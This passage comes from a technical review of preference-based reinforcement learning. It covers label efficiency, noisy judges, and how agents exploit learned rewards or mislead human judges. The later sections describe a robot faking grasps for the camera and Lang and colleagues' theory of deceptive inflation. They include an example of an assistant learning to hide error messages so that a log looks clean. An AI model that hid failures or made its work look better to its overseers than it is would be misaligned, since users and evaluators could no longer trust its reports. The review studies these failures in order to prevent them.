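Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour imagined behaviour, and they set $\lambda$ to 0 so that the search could place the agent anywhere on the map. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. The result is also little evidence about the value of searching for exploits in particular, because leaving out the high-reward searches didn't hurt performance on the map, but leaving out the disagreement searches did. Disagreement may have worked better here than in Atari because a position on a map has only two coordinates, which makes uncertainty easier to estimate.

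Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, and the researchers used the recordings to train the environment model. A contractor then spent eight hours watching 500 imagined clips of random behaviour and drawing a curve for each one to show how good each moment was. In a second round, a contractor spent two hours on 200 more clips, half of which the program had optimised for high predicted reward and half for low.

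The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained in the ordinary way on the true reward ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were all mistakes contractors made while exploring.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks apart and kept its reward at the maximum without doing the task. The ReQueST agent took its reward from the learned model instead, and it was the only one that could collect apples.

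Rahtz and colleagues still had to fix one loophole by hand. The contractors' reward curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. To prevent this, they added a bonus of 100 for making a nearby apple disappear. The whole process took 170 hours of human work, compared with about five hours for an Atari run in 2017. Most of that time went into the environment model, which could be reused for other tasks in the same arena.

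### Training a policy to expose the exploit

To repair a flawed hand-written reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let a policy exploit it in simulation. In each round, they compared each of $k$ runs of this policy with each of $k$ runs of the reference policy, which gave $k^2$ labels. They used 361 labels a round in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and 6,241 in one about pandemic lockdowns.

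This design immediately shows the judge any exploit the policy has learned. The researchers illustrate this with a toy problem in which the agent chooses one of $n$ actions and the flawed reward overvalues one of them. Their method corrects the error with a single comparison, while choosing pairs at random takes $n/2$ comparisons on average.

They tested the method on the four tasks with labels from a program. After two rounds, the method earned more true reward than every alternative in three tasks, and in the traffic task it matched the baseline that learned a reward from scratch. They later repeated the main comparison with nine runs per method, and no alternative did significantly better than their method once labelling had begun.

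Performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one. The original reward mattered more. When they replaced it with a random network in the tomato task, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance.

The method can also stop too early. Once the policy beats the reference policy and the reward ranks their runs correctly, further labels correct little, even if a better policy exists. A repaired reward also may not stay safe to optimise. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze their repaired rewards and trained new policies on them, the policies did well in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, however, performance eventually deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

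## How do fewer labels or mistaken labels change the results?

With online updating, people label clips from the agent being trained. A second agent will make different mistakes, so someone has to label new clips during every training run. Ibarz and colleagues found that recordings of an expert typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but many tasks have no expert to record. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued that human feedback was still too expensive for wide use, and they set out to reduce the number of labels without using demonstrations.

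### How PEBBLE saves labels

PEBBLE trains simulated robots in four steps, and repeats the last three.

1. The robot explores before anyone labels anything. For 10,000 time steps its only reward is a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The bonus is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in memory. A robot that lies twitching on the floor earns little and one that rolls over earns more, so the first clips a judge sees differ in ways worth judging.
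2. A judge compares pairs of clips, and the program trains three reward models on the labels. It usually asks about pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
3. The policy trains with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it stores past experience and learns from it many times over. The 2017 algorithms were on-policy. They learned from the latest behaviour and then discarded it, so they needed much more of it.
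4. Whenever the reward models change, the program recomputes the predicted reward of every step in memory.

The fourth step, rescoring stored moments, affects how long an exploit lasts. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 moments of an exploit, each stored with a predicted reward of 0.8. The judge rejects the exploit in a few clips, and the updated reward model now gives such moments −0.2. If the stored rewards stayed at 0.8, the policy would keep learning that the exploit earns a high reward until those moments dropped out of memory. With a memory of a million steps, as in the 2018 Atari experiments, that would take ten rounds of training. Rescoring corrects all 1,000 moments at once. But if an update makes the reward model overvalue something the agent did long ago, rescoring spreads that error just as fast.

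The 2018 Atari agents relied on rescoring, and in 2021 Lee and colleagues measured how much it contributed. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, rescoring improved performance significantly with 1,400 labels, and exploring first improved it further.

The PEBBLE paper tested its method with an oracle as the judge on three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and six robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, two standard sets of simulated tasks. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE's walking and running agents matched agents trained with SAC on the true reward. The comparison method, which was the 2017 approach with a newer on-policy algorithm called PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Adding PEBBLE's exploration step to the comparison method helped on two of the three tasks, so some of PEBBLE's advantage came from exploration alone.

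PEBBLE also matched SAC on all six arm tasks, but these took far more labels. Four of the tasks had budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels, and the other two, sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer, had budgets of 25,000 or 50,000. At the Atari rate of 750 labels an hour, 50,000 labels would take a person about 67 hours.

The researchers also labelled clips themselves, taking at most an hour for each behaviour. They used 50 labels to teach the Hopper robot to backflip, compared with 900 in 2017, and 200 labels to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg.

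The one exploit the PEBBLE paper describes involved a hand-written reward. Walker, a two-legged robot, earned the maximum score on its benchmark task while walking on one leg. With 200 human labels, the researchers trained it to use both. This shows that a person can ask for something the benchmark's designers left out. The example is weaker evidence that PEBBLE's reward models resist exploitation, because the researchers knew which fault to look for. It also shows a weakness in experiments that use the benchmark's reward as the oracle, because walking on one leg would be scored as a complete success.

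### Simulating imperfect judges

An oracle never errs, so a method can look efficient because it relies on every label being right. Lee and colleagues designed the *B-Pref* benchmark to test this. Its simulated judges choose between two clips of $H$ steps with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$. The oracle has $\gamma = 1$, which weights all steps equally, and an infinite $\beta$, which makes it always choose the larger total. Each of the other judges departs from the oracle in one way:

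- the imperfectly rational judge has $\beta = 1$, so it often errs on close pairs but rarely on obvious ones;
- the short-sighted judge has $\gamma = 0.9$, so the end of a clip counts most;
- the skipping judge gives no label if both clips earn too little;
- the tie-calling judge reports a tie if the two totals are close;
- the mistaken judge reverses the correct label 10% of the time, however obvious the answer.

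The thresholds for skipping and for calling ties rise as the agent improves. Each is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If the policy gets a total reward of 500 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, so each threshold is 2.5.

For example, a judge might compare two clips of ten steps each. In clip 1 the robot earns a reward of 3 on the first step only, and in clip 2 it earns 2 on the last step only. The oracle compares 3 with 2 and picks clip 1. The imperfectly rational judge compares the same totals, but with a gap of 1 it picks clip 1 with probability 0.73. The short-sighted judge multiplies the early reward by $0.9^9$, or 0.39, which reduces it to 1.16, so it picks clip 2 every time.

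The imperfectly rational judge would label about 73 out of a hundred similar pairs correctly, so the reward model could still learn which kind of clip is better. The short-sighted judge would label all hundred incorrectly.

In the B-Pref experiments, PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method did fairly well with judges that gave only correct labels, including those that skipped pairs or declared ties. Both methods often did poorly with the judge that made mistakes and the judge that was imperfectly rational. PEBBLE did better than the PPO method in most tasks, especially with the robot arm.

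*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's scores with most of these judges, and with a mistaken judge that was wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%. The Walker and Quadruped columns show true reward, and the others show success rates.

| Judge | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
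| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The judge's short-sightedness did little harm outside Walker, even though it causes systematic errors. This is probably because a robot that walks well at the end of a clip usually walked well at the start too, so the bias seldom changes which clip the judge prefers. The bias would matter more in a task where an early mistake decides the outcome.

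Skipping pairs of poor clips helped on Quadruped in both sets of experiments, but it badly hurt the frozen reward models of Tien and colleagues. This may be because the B-Pref judge's threshold moved with the policy, so the judge still compared poor clips while the robot still performed badly.

B-Pref also compared three schedules for the same number of labels: constant, front-loaded as in the Atari experiments, and back-loaded. The choice made little difference in most tasks, so there was no clear benefit to saving labels for the end, when a practised policy may be best at finding errors in the reward model.

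### The 2018 noise test

Ibarz and colleagues had already tested how random labelling mistakes affect their Atari agents. They estimated that their contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, then had the oracle make mistakes at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where such errors partly explain the poor result with human labels. Many pairs in that game are ties, so a mistake in one of the few informative labels probably matters more than a mistake in Pong.

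A 10% error rate seems to have done more damage in B-Pref than in most Atari games. The Atari agents had 6,800 labels and recordings of an expert playing, while B-Pref's walking robots had 500 to 2,000 labels and no recordings. The Atari reward model also allowed for random answers, which limited the effect of any one mistake.

Lee and colleagues tried what they describe as the same correction in B-Pref, and it hardly helped. But they applied it to the labels instead of the predictions, replacing a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05, which doesn't limit the loss. If the predicted totals differ by 10 and the judge picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is still about 9.5. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether the original correction works.

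### Learning more from each label

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two sources of training data to PEBBLE that need no further judgments. The first is pseudo-labelling, in which the program draws pairs of clips that nobody has judged. If the reward model gives one clip a probability of being preferred above 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, the program uses that prediction as a training label. The second is cropping, in which the program cuts a shorter stretch from each clip of a labelled pair and keeps the label, assuming that the judge would still prefer the same one.

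SURF matched training on the true reward in four of six robot arm tasks. In one of them, opening a window, it did so with 400 labels, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. Both of SURF's additions helped on Walker with 100 labels. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different way of learning from unlabelled data, using Atari screens, and found that it helped little and made training less stable.

Pseudo-labels and cropping can't reveal an exploit, and they might reinforce one. If a reward model wrongly gave a near miss in Hero a 0.995 chance of beating a kill, SURF, with a threshold of 0.99, would turn this error into a pseudo-label and train on it. Cropping could also create the error. If a clip ends with a kill and the program cuts off the ending, the remaining footage shows the agent taking aim, but the label still marks the clip as better. This would train the reward model to give reward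 too early, which is the error agents exploited in Hero. Park and colleagues didn't test for either problem. Their tasks also give reward at nearly every step, so a crop is usually as informative as the whole clip.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the agent does between labels. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and adds a bonus where they disagree:

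$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t \, r_{\text{std}}$$

The first term is the average of the three predictions, the second is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If the models predict 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the total at the start of training is 0.227. The bonus is small, but it can change which action the agent chooses when the actions otherwise score about the same.

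With 500 labels, RUNE raised PEBBLE's success rate from 86% to 99% at closing a window and from 80% to 100% at closing a door. With 10,000 labels, it raised the rate on the Sweep Into task from 80% to 100%. Each figure comes from five runs. Both of PEBBLE's 80% results have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four successful runs and one complete failure would produce. The improvement on each of those two tasks could therefore be due to a single failed PEBBLE run.

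RUNE gives the agent a bonus for behaviour whose reward the labels leave uncertain. This helps while a judge is still labelling, because the judge sees overvalued behaviour sooner. It would be risky with a frozen reward model, because the bonus would draw the agent to behaviour whose predicted reward is least reliable.

### Filtering suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for judges who make mistakes. It relies on the common finding that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is therefore more likely than others to be wrong.

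For each label that picks a winner, RIME computes $-\ln \hat P$, where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability of the judge's choice. It trains on the label if the result is below a threshold

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + 0.5\,\rho + \beta_t s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss on trusted labels at the last update, and $s$ measures how widely the values of $-\ln \hat P$ vary. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter. If $-\ln \hat P$ exceeds 6.9, meaning the reward model gave the judge's choice less than one chance in a thousand, RIME trains on the reversed label. RIME also trains the reward model on PEBBLE's exploration bonus before any labels arrive, so that the filter doesn't start from a random network.

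Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with earlier methods at five rates of random mistakes, up to 30%. The table gives averages over all five rates.

| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| RIME | 838 | 602 | 416 | 86% | 52% | 42% |

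SURF and RUNE both improve on PEBBLE when every label is correct, but they did worse than PEBBLE in all six tasks tested with mistaken labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that trying to use fewer labels has made methods too dependent on good ones. SURF's pseudo-labels may multiply a judge's mistakes, because a reward model that has learned a mistake can repeat it when labelling thousands of new pairs.

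RIME still needed more labels as mistakes became more common. On Walker with 30% mistakes, it scored 493 with 500 labels and 741 with 1,000. On Hammer with 20,000 labels, its success rate was 47% with 10% mistakes and 2% with 30%. With 80,000 labels, the success rate at 30% mistakes rose to 59%, but a person would need more than 100 hours to provide that many labels at the Atari rate.

The filter can also remove labels that correct an exploit, because they look just like mistaken labels. In both cases, the reward model gives one clip a high chance of winning and the judge picks the other. Suppose again that the reward model gives a near miss in Hero a 0.88 chance of beating a kill, and the judge picks the kill. Then $-\ln \hat P$ is 2.12. If $\rho$ and $s$ are both 0.5, the threshold is 2.44 at the start of training and 1.44 later. RIME would therefore train on the correction early on but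 discard it later, when the agent is more practised. If the reward model gave the near miss a chance extremely close to 1, RIME would reverse the judge's label and strengthen the exploit.

This is an inference from the rule, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it. They did foresee that the filter could reject correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour, and included $\beta_t s$ to accept more of them. RIME also applies the filter again at each training step, so it can readmit a rejected label if other labels change the reward model's prediction.

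### Narrowing the search with demonstrations

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) combines demonstrations with preferences, as Ibarz and colleagues did, and proves how much the demonstrations can reduce the need for preference labels. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to imitate $n$ expert runs. It then uses preference labels to choose among only those policies whose behaviour stays within a certain distance of the imitator's.

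The permitted distance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. The total true reward lost over $T$ rounds of comparisons is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits any situation. For a fixed number of comparisons, the loss approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. In experiments that included MuJoCo robots, BRIDGE lost less reward than imitation alone or online preferences alone.

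A limit of this kind rules out many exploits before the agent can try them, because an expert would rarely spin an arm at full speed or shoot past the same spider ten times. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator is already optimal, and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a score that is a weighted sum of features the algorithm already knows. The second assumption excludes failures in which a reward model relies on the wrong feature or never receives the right one.

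### What the agent's score can hide

Nearly all of these comparisons measure the true reward or success rate of the agent that trained alongside the reward model. They don't test whether the finished reward model could train a new agent. McKinney and colleagues found that these two tests can lead to opposite conclusions.

When Liang and colleagues tested smaller label budgets, they stopped collecting labels partway through training, so the agents finished training on a frozen reward model. Agents trained with PEBBLE still opened a drawer 94% of the time with 5,000 labels, compared with 98% with 10,000. Exploitation evidently did not ruin those runs, but the agents were already partly trained when the labels stopped, so this was an easier test than training new agents from scratch on the frozen reward model.

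Liang and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between learned and true reward, and found that RUNE's reward models were closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's. They used the behaviour of a random policy for its wide coverage, but a robot arm that moves at random seldom opens a door, so the distance may be a poor measure of the reward models' accuracy near success. B-Pref's plots show learned reward tracking true reward reasonably well, but they cover only runs of the trained policy, where the reward model had the most relevant labels.

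True reward alone also can't separate exploitation from slow learning, so SURF's average of 211 on Walker could reflect either.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes tend to cancel out. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three independent labels on the same pair is right 97% of the time. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, the majority of three labels is right only 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 labels is right 85% of the time. Judges don't normally label the same pair repeatedly, but a reward model combines labels on similar clips in much the same way. This is why more labels helped RIME, and why random mistakes are so damaging when labels are few.

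People's labelling mistakes may not be random. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach Hopper to backflip, telling them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward from 2017, yet with 100 of these labels RIME trained the robot to do consecutive backflips and clearly beat PEBBLE. If 40% of the labels had been wrong at random, 100 would probably have been too few. Some of the disagreements may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had found that a hand-written reward produced a less elegant flip than human judgement. Others may have been between clips of similar quality and had little effect on the policy.

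Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to detect. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests RIME on errors that depend on the clips' content, using three walking and running robots and three arm tasks. It also examines whether language models make such errors as judges. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares reward models, including one trained with an adapted version of RIME, on crowd workers' labels for walking and navigation tasks and on a separate set of labels for arm tasks. The labels in *PrefMoE* are fixed in advance, so no later label can correct an exploit.

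RIME's filter relies on wrong labels contradicting the pattern in the other labels. If a judge consistently prefers the faster robot, even when it is about to fall, the wrong labels agree with one another. The reward model can learn "faster is better" early in training, and the filter may then reject the few labels that contradict this.

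## Can agents mislead the people who judge the clips?

Judges also make systematic mistakes because of how the agent behaves. OpenAI's grasping robot held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to estimate depth.

OpenAI's brief account includes a short animation but no figures for how often the robot fooled its judges or how well it grasped once the lines were there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the object as a ball in a simulation and write that the judges "sometimes" believed the hand was holding it. The case is good evidence that a robot can mislead a judge, but it doesn't show how common this is.

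### Fooling a judge without trying to

A robot can learn to "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, without knowing that anyone is watching. Early in training to grasp a ball, the arm moves at random, and in some clips the hand happens to pass between the camera and the ball. On a flat video, this looks more like a grasp than a hand off to one side does, so the judge picks that clip. The reward model then predicts more reward for such positions, and the policy moves the hand there more often.

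The fake grasp is probably also easier to learn. A real grasp requires the hand to be at the right depth and the fingers to close at the right moment, while a fake only requires the hand to be somewhere along a line. Suppose the judge can't tell the two apart, so the reward model gives both a 1 and a miss 0. If the robot succeeds at 95% of its fakes and 30% of its real grasps, faking averages a reward of 0.95 per attempt and grasping averages 0.30. Faking would still average more if real grasps worked 90% of the time.

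The near misses in Hero depended on an error in the reward model, and a judge who saw them would have rejected them. In the grasping case, the reward model correctly predicts that the judge will approve, so its accuracy on held-out labels would be high. Online updating would send the judge more clips of the hovering hand, and each new label on footage from the same camera would strengthen the behaviour.

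Giving the reward model better information wouldn't help either, because the missing information has to reach the judge. In the Feeding task, policies failed when the reward model received no information about the food and succeeded when it did. Here, even if the reward model received the exact positions of the hand and the ball, the labels would still train it to reward a hand in front of the ball.

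### What the judges saw and were told

In the main 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues showed contractors robot clips of 1.5 seconds and Atari clips of about 1.7 seconds. The contractors had to pick the clip in which better things happened, counting only events they saw in the clips. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

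The instructions also covered some clips that left something out. If a clip started after the character had died, judges were told to treat it as average play. In the pendulum task, where the pendulum could slide off the side of the screen, they were told to prefer an upright pendulum in view to one out of view. The researchers expected many other pairs with an out-of-view pendulum to end in "can't tell", which gives the reward model no label. Leaving the screen could therefore count against a robot, but mainly when the other clip showed success.

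In Q\*bert, a person can miss a lot even when everything is on the screen. The instructions said that the agent should change the colour of as many blocks as possible without jumping off the side or running into enemies. To compare two clips, each less than two seconds long, the judge had to notice which blocks had changed. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this difficulty may have kept the agent from clearing the first level.

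The synthetic oracle labeled clips of the same length, and agents trained on its labels eventually performed nearly as well as those trained on the true score. The clips evidently contained enough information, but people had trouble extracting it. Clip length can't fully explain this difficulty, because in 2018 human labels on equally short Q\*bert clips worked about as well as synthetic ones when the agent also had an expert's recordings.

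There is no evidence that the Q\*bert agent misled its judges. When judges miss events at random, they add noise to the labels, but collecting more labels can average it out. The grasping robot posed a harder problem because its position determined what the judge could see.

### A theory of judges who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what preference learning produces when judges see only part of the agent's behaviour. In their model, the judge uses each observation, such as a video or a log, to form a belief about what probably happened, then compares two observations by the total reward expected under those beliefs.

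$G$ is the true total reward of a run, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the total the judge expects after seeing the observation. Their averages over a policy's runs, $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$, measure how good the policy is and how good it looks to the judge. If the training method assumes the judge saw everything, it learns the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ even with unlimited labels.

The judge can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two average errors:

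$$E^+ = \text{average of } \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \text{average of } \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ measures how far the judge overestimates the policy's runs, and $E^-$ how far the judge underestimates them. It follows that

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the truly best policy and the judge overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if it earns less true reward than the best policy and the judge underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

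They proved that if a policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that a given situation always produces the same observation. The result follows from the equation because the policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore be larger, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. These definitions don't refer to the agent's intentions.

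In one small example, an assistant installs software while the judge reads only a log. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. If the log is empty, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed, and hid the error.

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, skipping 0 and a visible failure −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the judge sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the judge values the log at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

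| What the assistant does | True average | Average as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts it and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts it and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips it | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this judge's labels favours hiding errors. With these numbers, it would stop doing so only if the judge believed that more than five in six empty logs hid a failure. But a sceptical judge can cause problems too. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and an assistant facing such a judge learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

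Lang and colleagues confirmed both effects by training policies on the choices of a simulated judge. They didn't test people, and their model is simpler than a person because the judge's belief depends on the observation but not on which policy produced it. They note that a judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment would, on average, value the policy correctly. A real judge who has learned that a robot tends to hover in front of the ball might therefore become harder to fool.

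### When the judge sees correctly but rewards the wrong thing

In 2018, some human judges misled agents without misreading the clips. They were trying to help by rewarding or punishing things the game doesn't score, which researchers call reward shaping. Reward shaping had worked well in 2017, when judges gave credit for progress towards passing a car in Enduro, and Ibarz and colleagues think it probably explains why human labels did better than synthetic ones in Beamrider.

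In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge punished deaths and the agent became passive. Deaths are easy to see in a short clip, but most clips of this game contain no points. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to penalise dying long before it learned what to reward, and an agent that hardly moves seldom dies. This explanation is an inference, and random labelling mistakes also contributed to the poor result.

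In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes learned to drop the ball, because the game then restarted with an easy one to hit. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for a hit and −0.3 for a dropped ball. If the agent drops the ball and hits the next one, it gets a predicted reward of 0.7 but loses a point in Pong.

A judge would understandably value hits, because a 1.7-second clip often shows the paddle meeting the ball but not the result. The 2017 instructions for Breakout also listed hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks. Each judgment is reasonable for the clip being judged, but the behaviour that earns the most reward under these judgments isn't what the judge wanted.

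Ibarz and colleagues expected human judges to do especially well in games that require a lot of exploration. The labels show that the judge preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But this preference produced what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

They don't explain how a pit forms, but a plausible cause is a judge who rewards progress without taking the reward back when the agent retreats. Suppose each step towards an unexplored door earns 1 and each step away earns 0. An agent that paces back and forth earns 5 every ten steps for as long as it keeps pacing, while an agent that walks through the door stops earning. A penalty of 1 for each step away would cancel the reward from pacing, as potential-based shaping does. But a judge who compares unrelated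 clips has no easy way to make the penalties match the rewards.

### Judging an agent by what it usually does

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people judge an action by comparing it with how the learner has been behaving, and argued that algorithms should account for this. Ibarz and colleagues cite the paper as having argued that people are bad at shaping rewards, which is harsher on people than the original argument.

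In one experiment, researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50, the harshest punishment, and 50, the greatest reward. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

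| Earlier behaviour | Average score for the same first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the policy currently does. If three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of 4 for a learner that always picks the worst, and −5 for a learner that always picks the best. Once the learner always picks the best action, its advantage is 0, so praise for that action fades as the learner picks it more often.

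An algorithm that treats a trainer's feedback as a fixed reward can learn the wrong behavior from it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot running TAMER, which learns a reward function from a trainer's scores. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst of rewards, so the algorithm lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still.

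Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly, so any praise makes an action more likely. One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can still learn poor behaviour, even from feedback in the form of advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) describes this problem and proposes a version that they proved converges.

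Comparing clips should avoid part of this problem. If a judge expects the same of the agent in both clips, that expectation doesn't affect which clip the judge prefers. But Atari clips start in different situations, and a judge may expect less of an agent in a difficult position. Such a judge could prefer a narrow escape to a routine success, and a reward model that adds up reward within each clip would then learn to reward getting into trouble. This effect on comparisons is inferred, since MacGlashan and colleagues tested only scores for single steps.

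### Better or more realistic?

A judge can also give a bad answer because of the question asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) considers clips that come from a world model, a network that predicts what would happen next, instead of from the real environment. A policy trained inside a world model can exploit the model's mistakes.

In one example, an imagined clip shows an agent reaching the exit of a maze in seven steps. In another clip, the agent takes only three steps because it passes through a wall. A judge asked which clip is better may choose the faster one, and the label then rewards an impossible shortcut. The same judge may well choose the slower clip if asked which is more realistic.

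The answers to the second question train the world model, not a reward model. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces each clip's total reward with the clip's log probability under the world model. Training therefore raises the probability of the realistic clip and lowers that of the clip showing a walk through the wall.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue for the contrast between the two questions without having put either question to people. They used a program that preferred whichever prediction was closer to the truth. They found that learning a world model from such labels alone takes about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 observed moves. Repairing an existing model takes fewer labels. In mazes of ten by ten squares, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% when the program concentrated on moves the model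 was unsure about, and to 93.2% when it didn't.

The problem could affect methods such as ReQueST, in which people label imagined behaviour. It shouldn't affect the ordinary Atari clips, which come from the real game and so can show only what the game allows.

### Which remedies fit which mistake?

Better views are the most direct remedy for a judge who can't see what happened. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the grasping failure to people watching from one perspective. OpenAI kept that perspective and added depth cues, while a second camera would let the judge see past the hand. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) judges robot progress using a front view and views from cameras on the robot's wrists. The wrist views often take precedence in deciding whether a grasp is real, and a serious failure visible in any one view outweighs apparent success in the others. A robot would then have to appear successful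 from every angle, which is harder to do by accident. Another view would not help in Pong, where the judge could already see the ball being dropped.

Longer clips suit the Pong and Breakout cases better. A judge who saw the drop, the restart and the easy hit in one clip could weigh them together, and a minute of pacing in front of a door doesn't look like exploration. But a clip of 1,000 steps lasts 67 seconds, so watching a pair at normal speed takes over two minutes. A judge could label about 27 pairs an hour instead of 750, and 5,500 labels would take roughly 200 hours instead of seven.

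More footage from the same angle wouldn't expose a fake grasp unless the robot also had to do something that requires a real one, such as lifting the ball. Some consequences also come too late for any clip to show. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes judges who see too little of an interaction from people who fail to predict its consequences. Showing the consequences helps the second group only if the footage runs long enough to include them.

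Changing the question helps when it directs the judge to what went wrong. Asking whether the fingers are visibly closed around the ball might catch the grasping robot, just as the pendulum instructions favoured an upright pendulum in view, whereas asking about realism wouldn't, because a hand hovering in front of a ball is realistic. The question about fingers would also reward the robot for showing its grip to the camera. Taken too far, showing the grip becomes overjustification, where the robot holds the ball awkwardly to keep its fingers visible.

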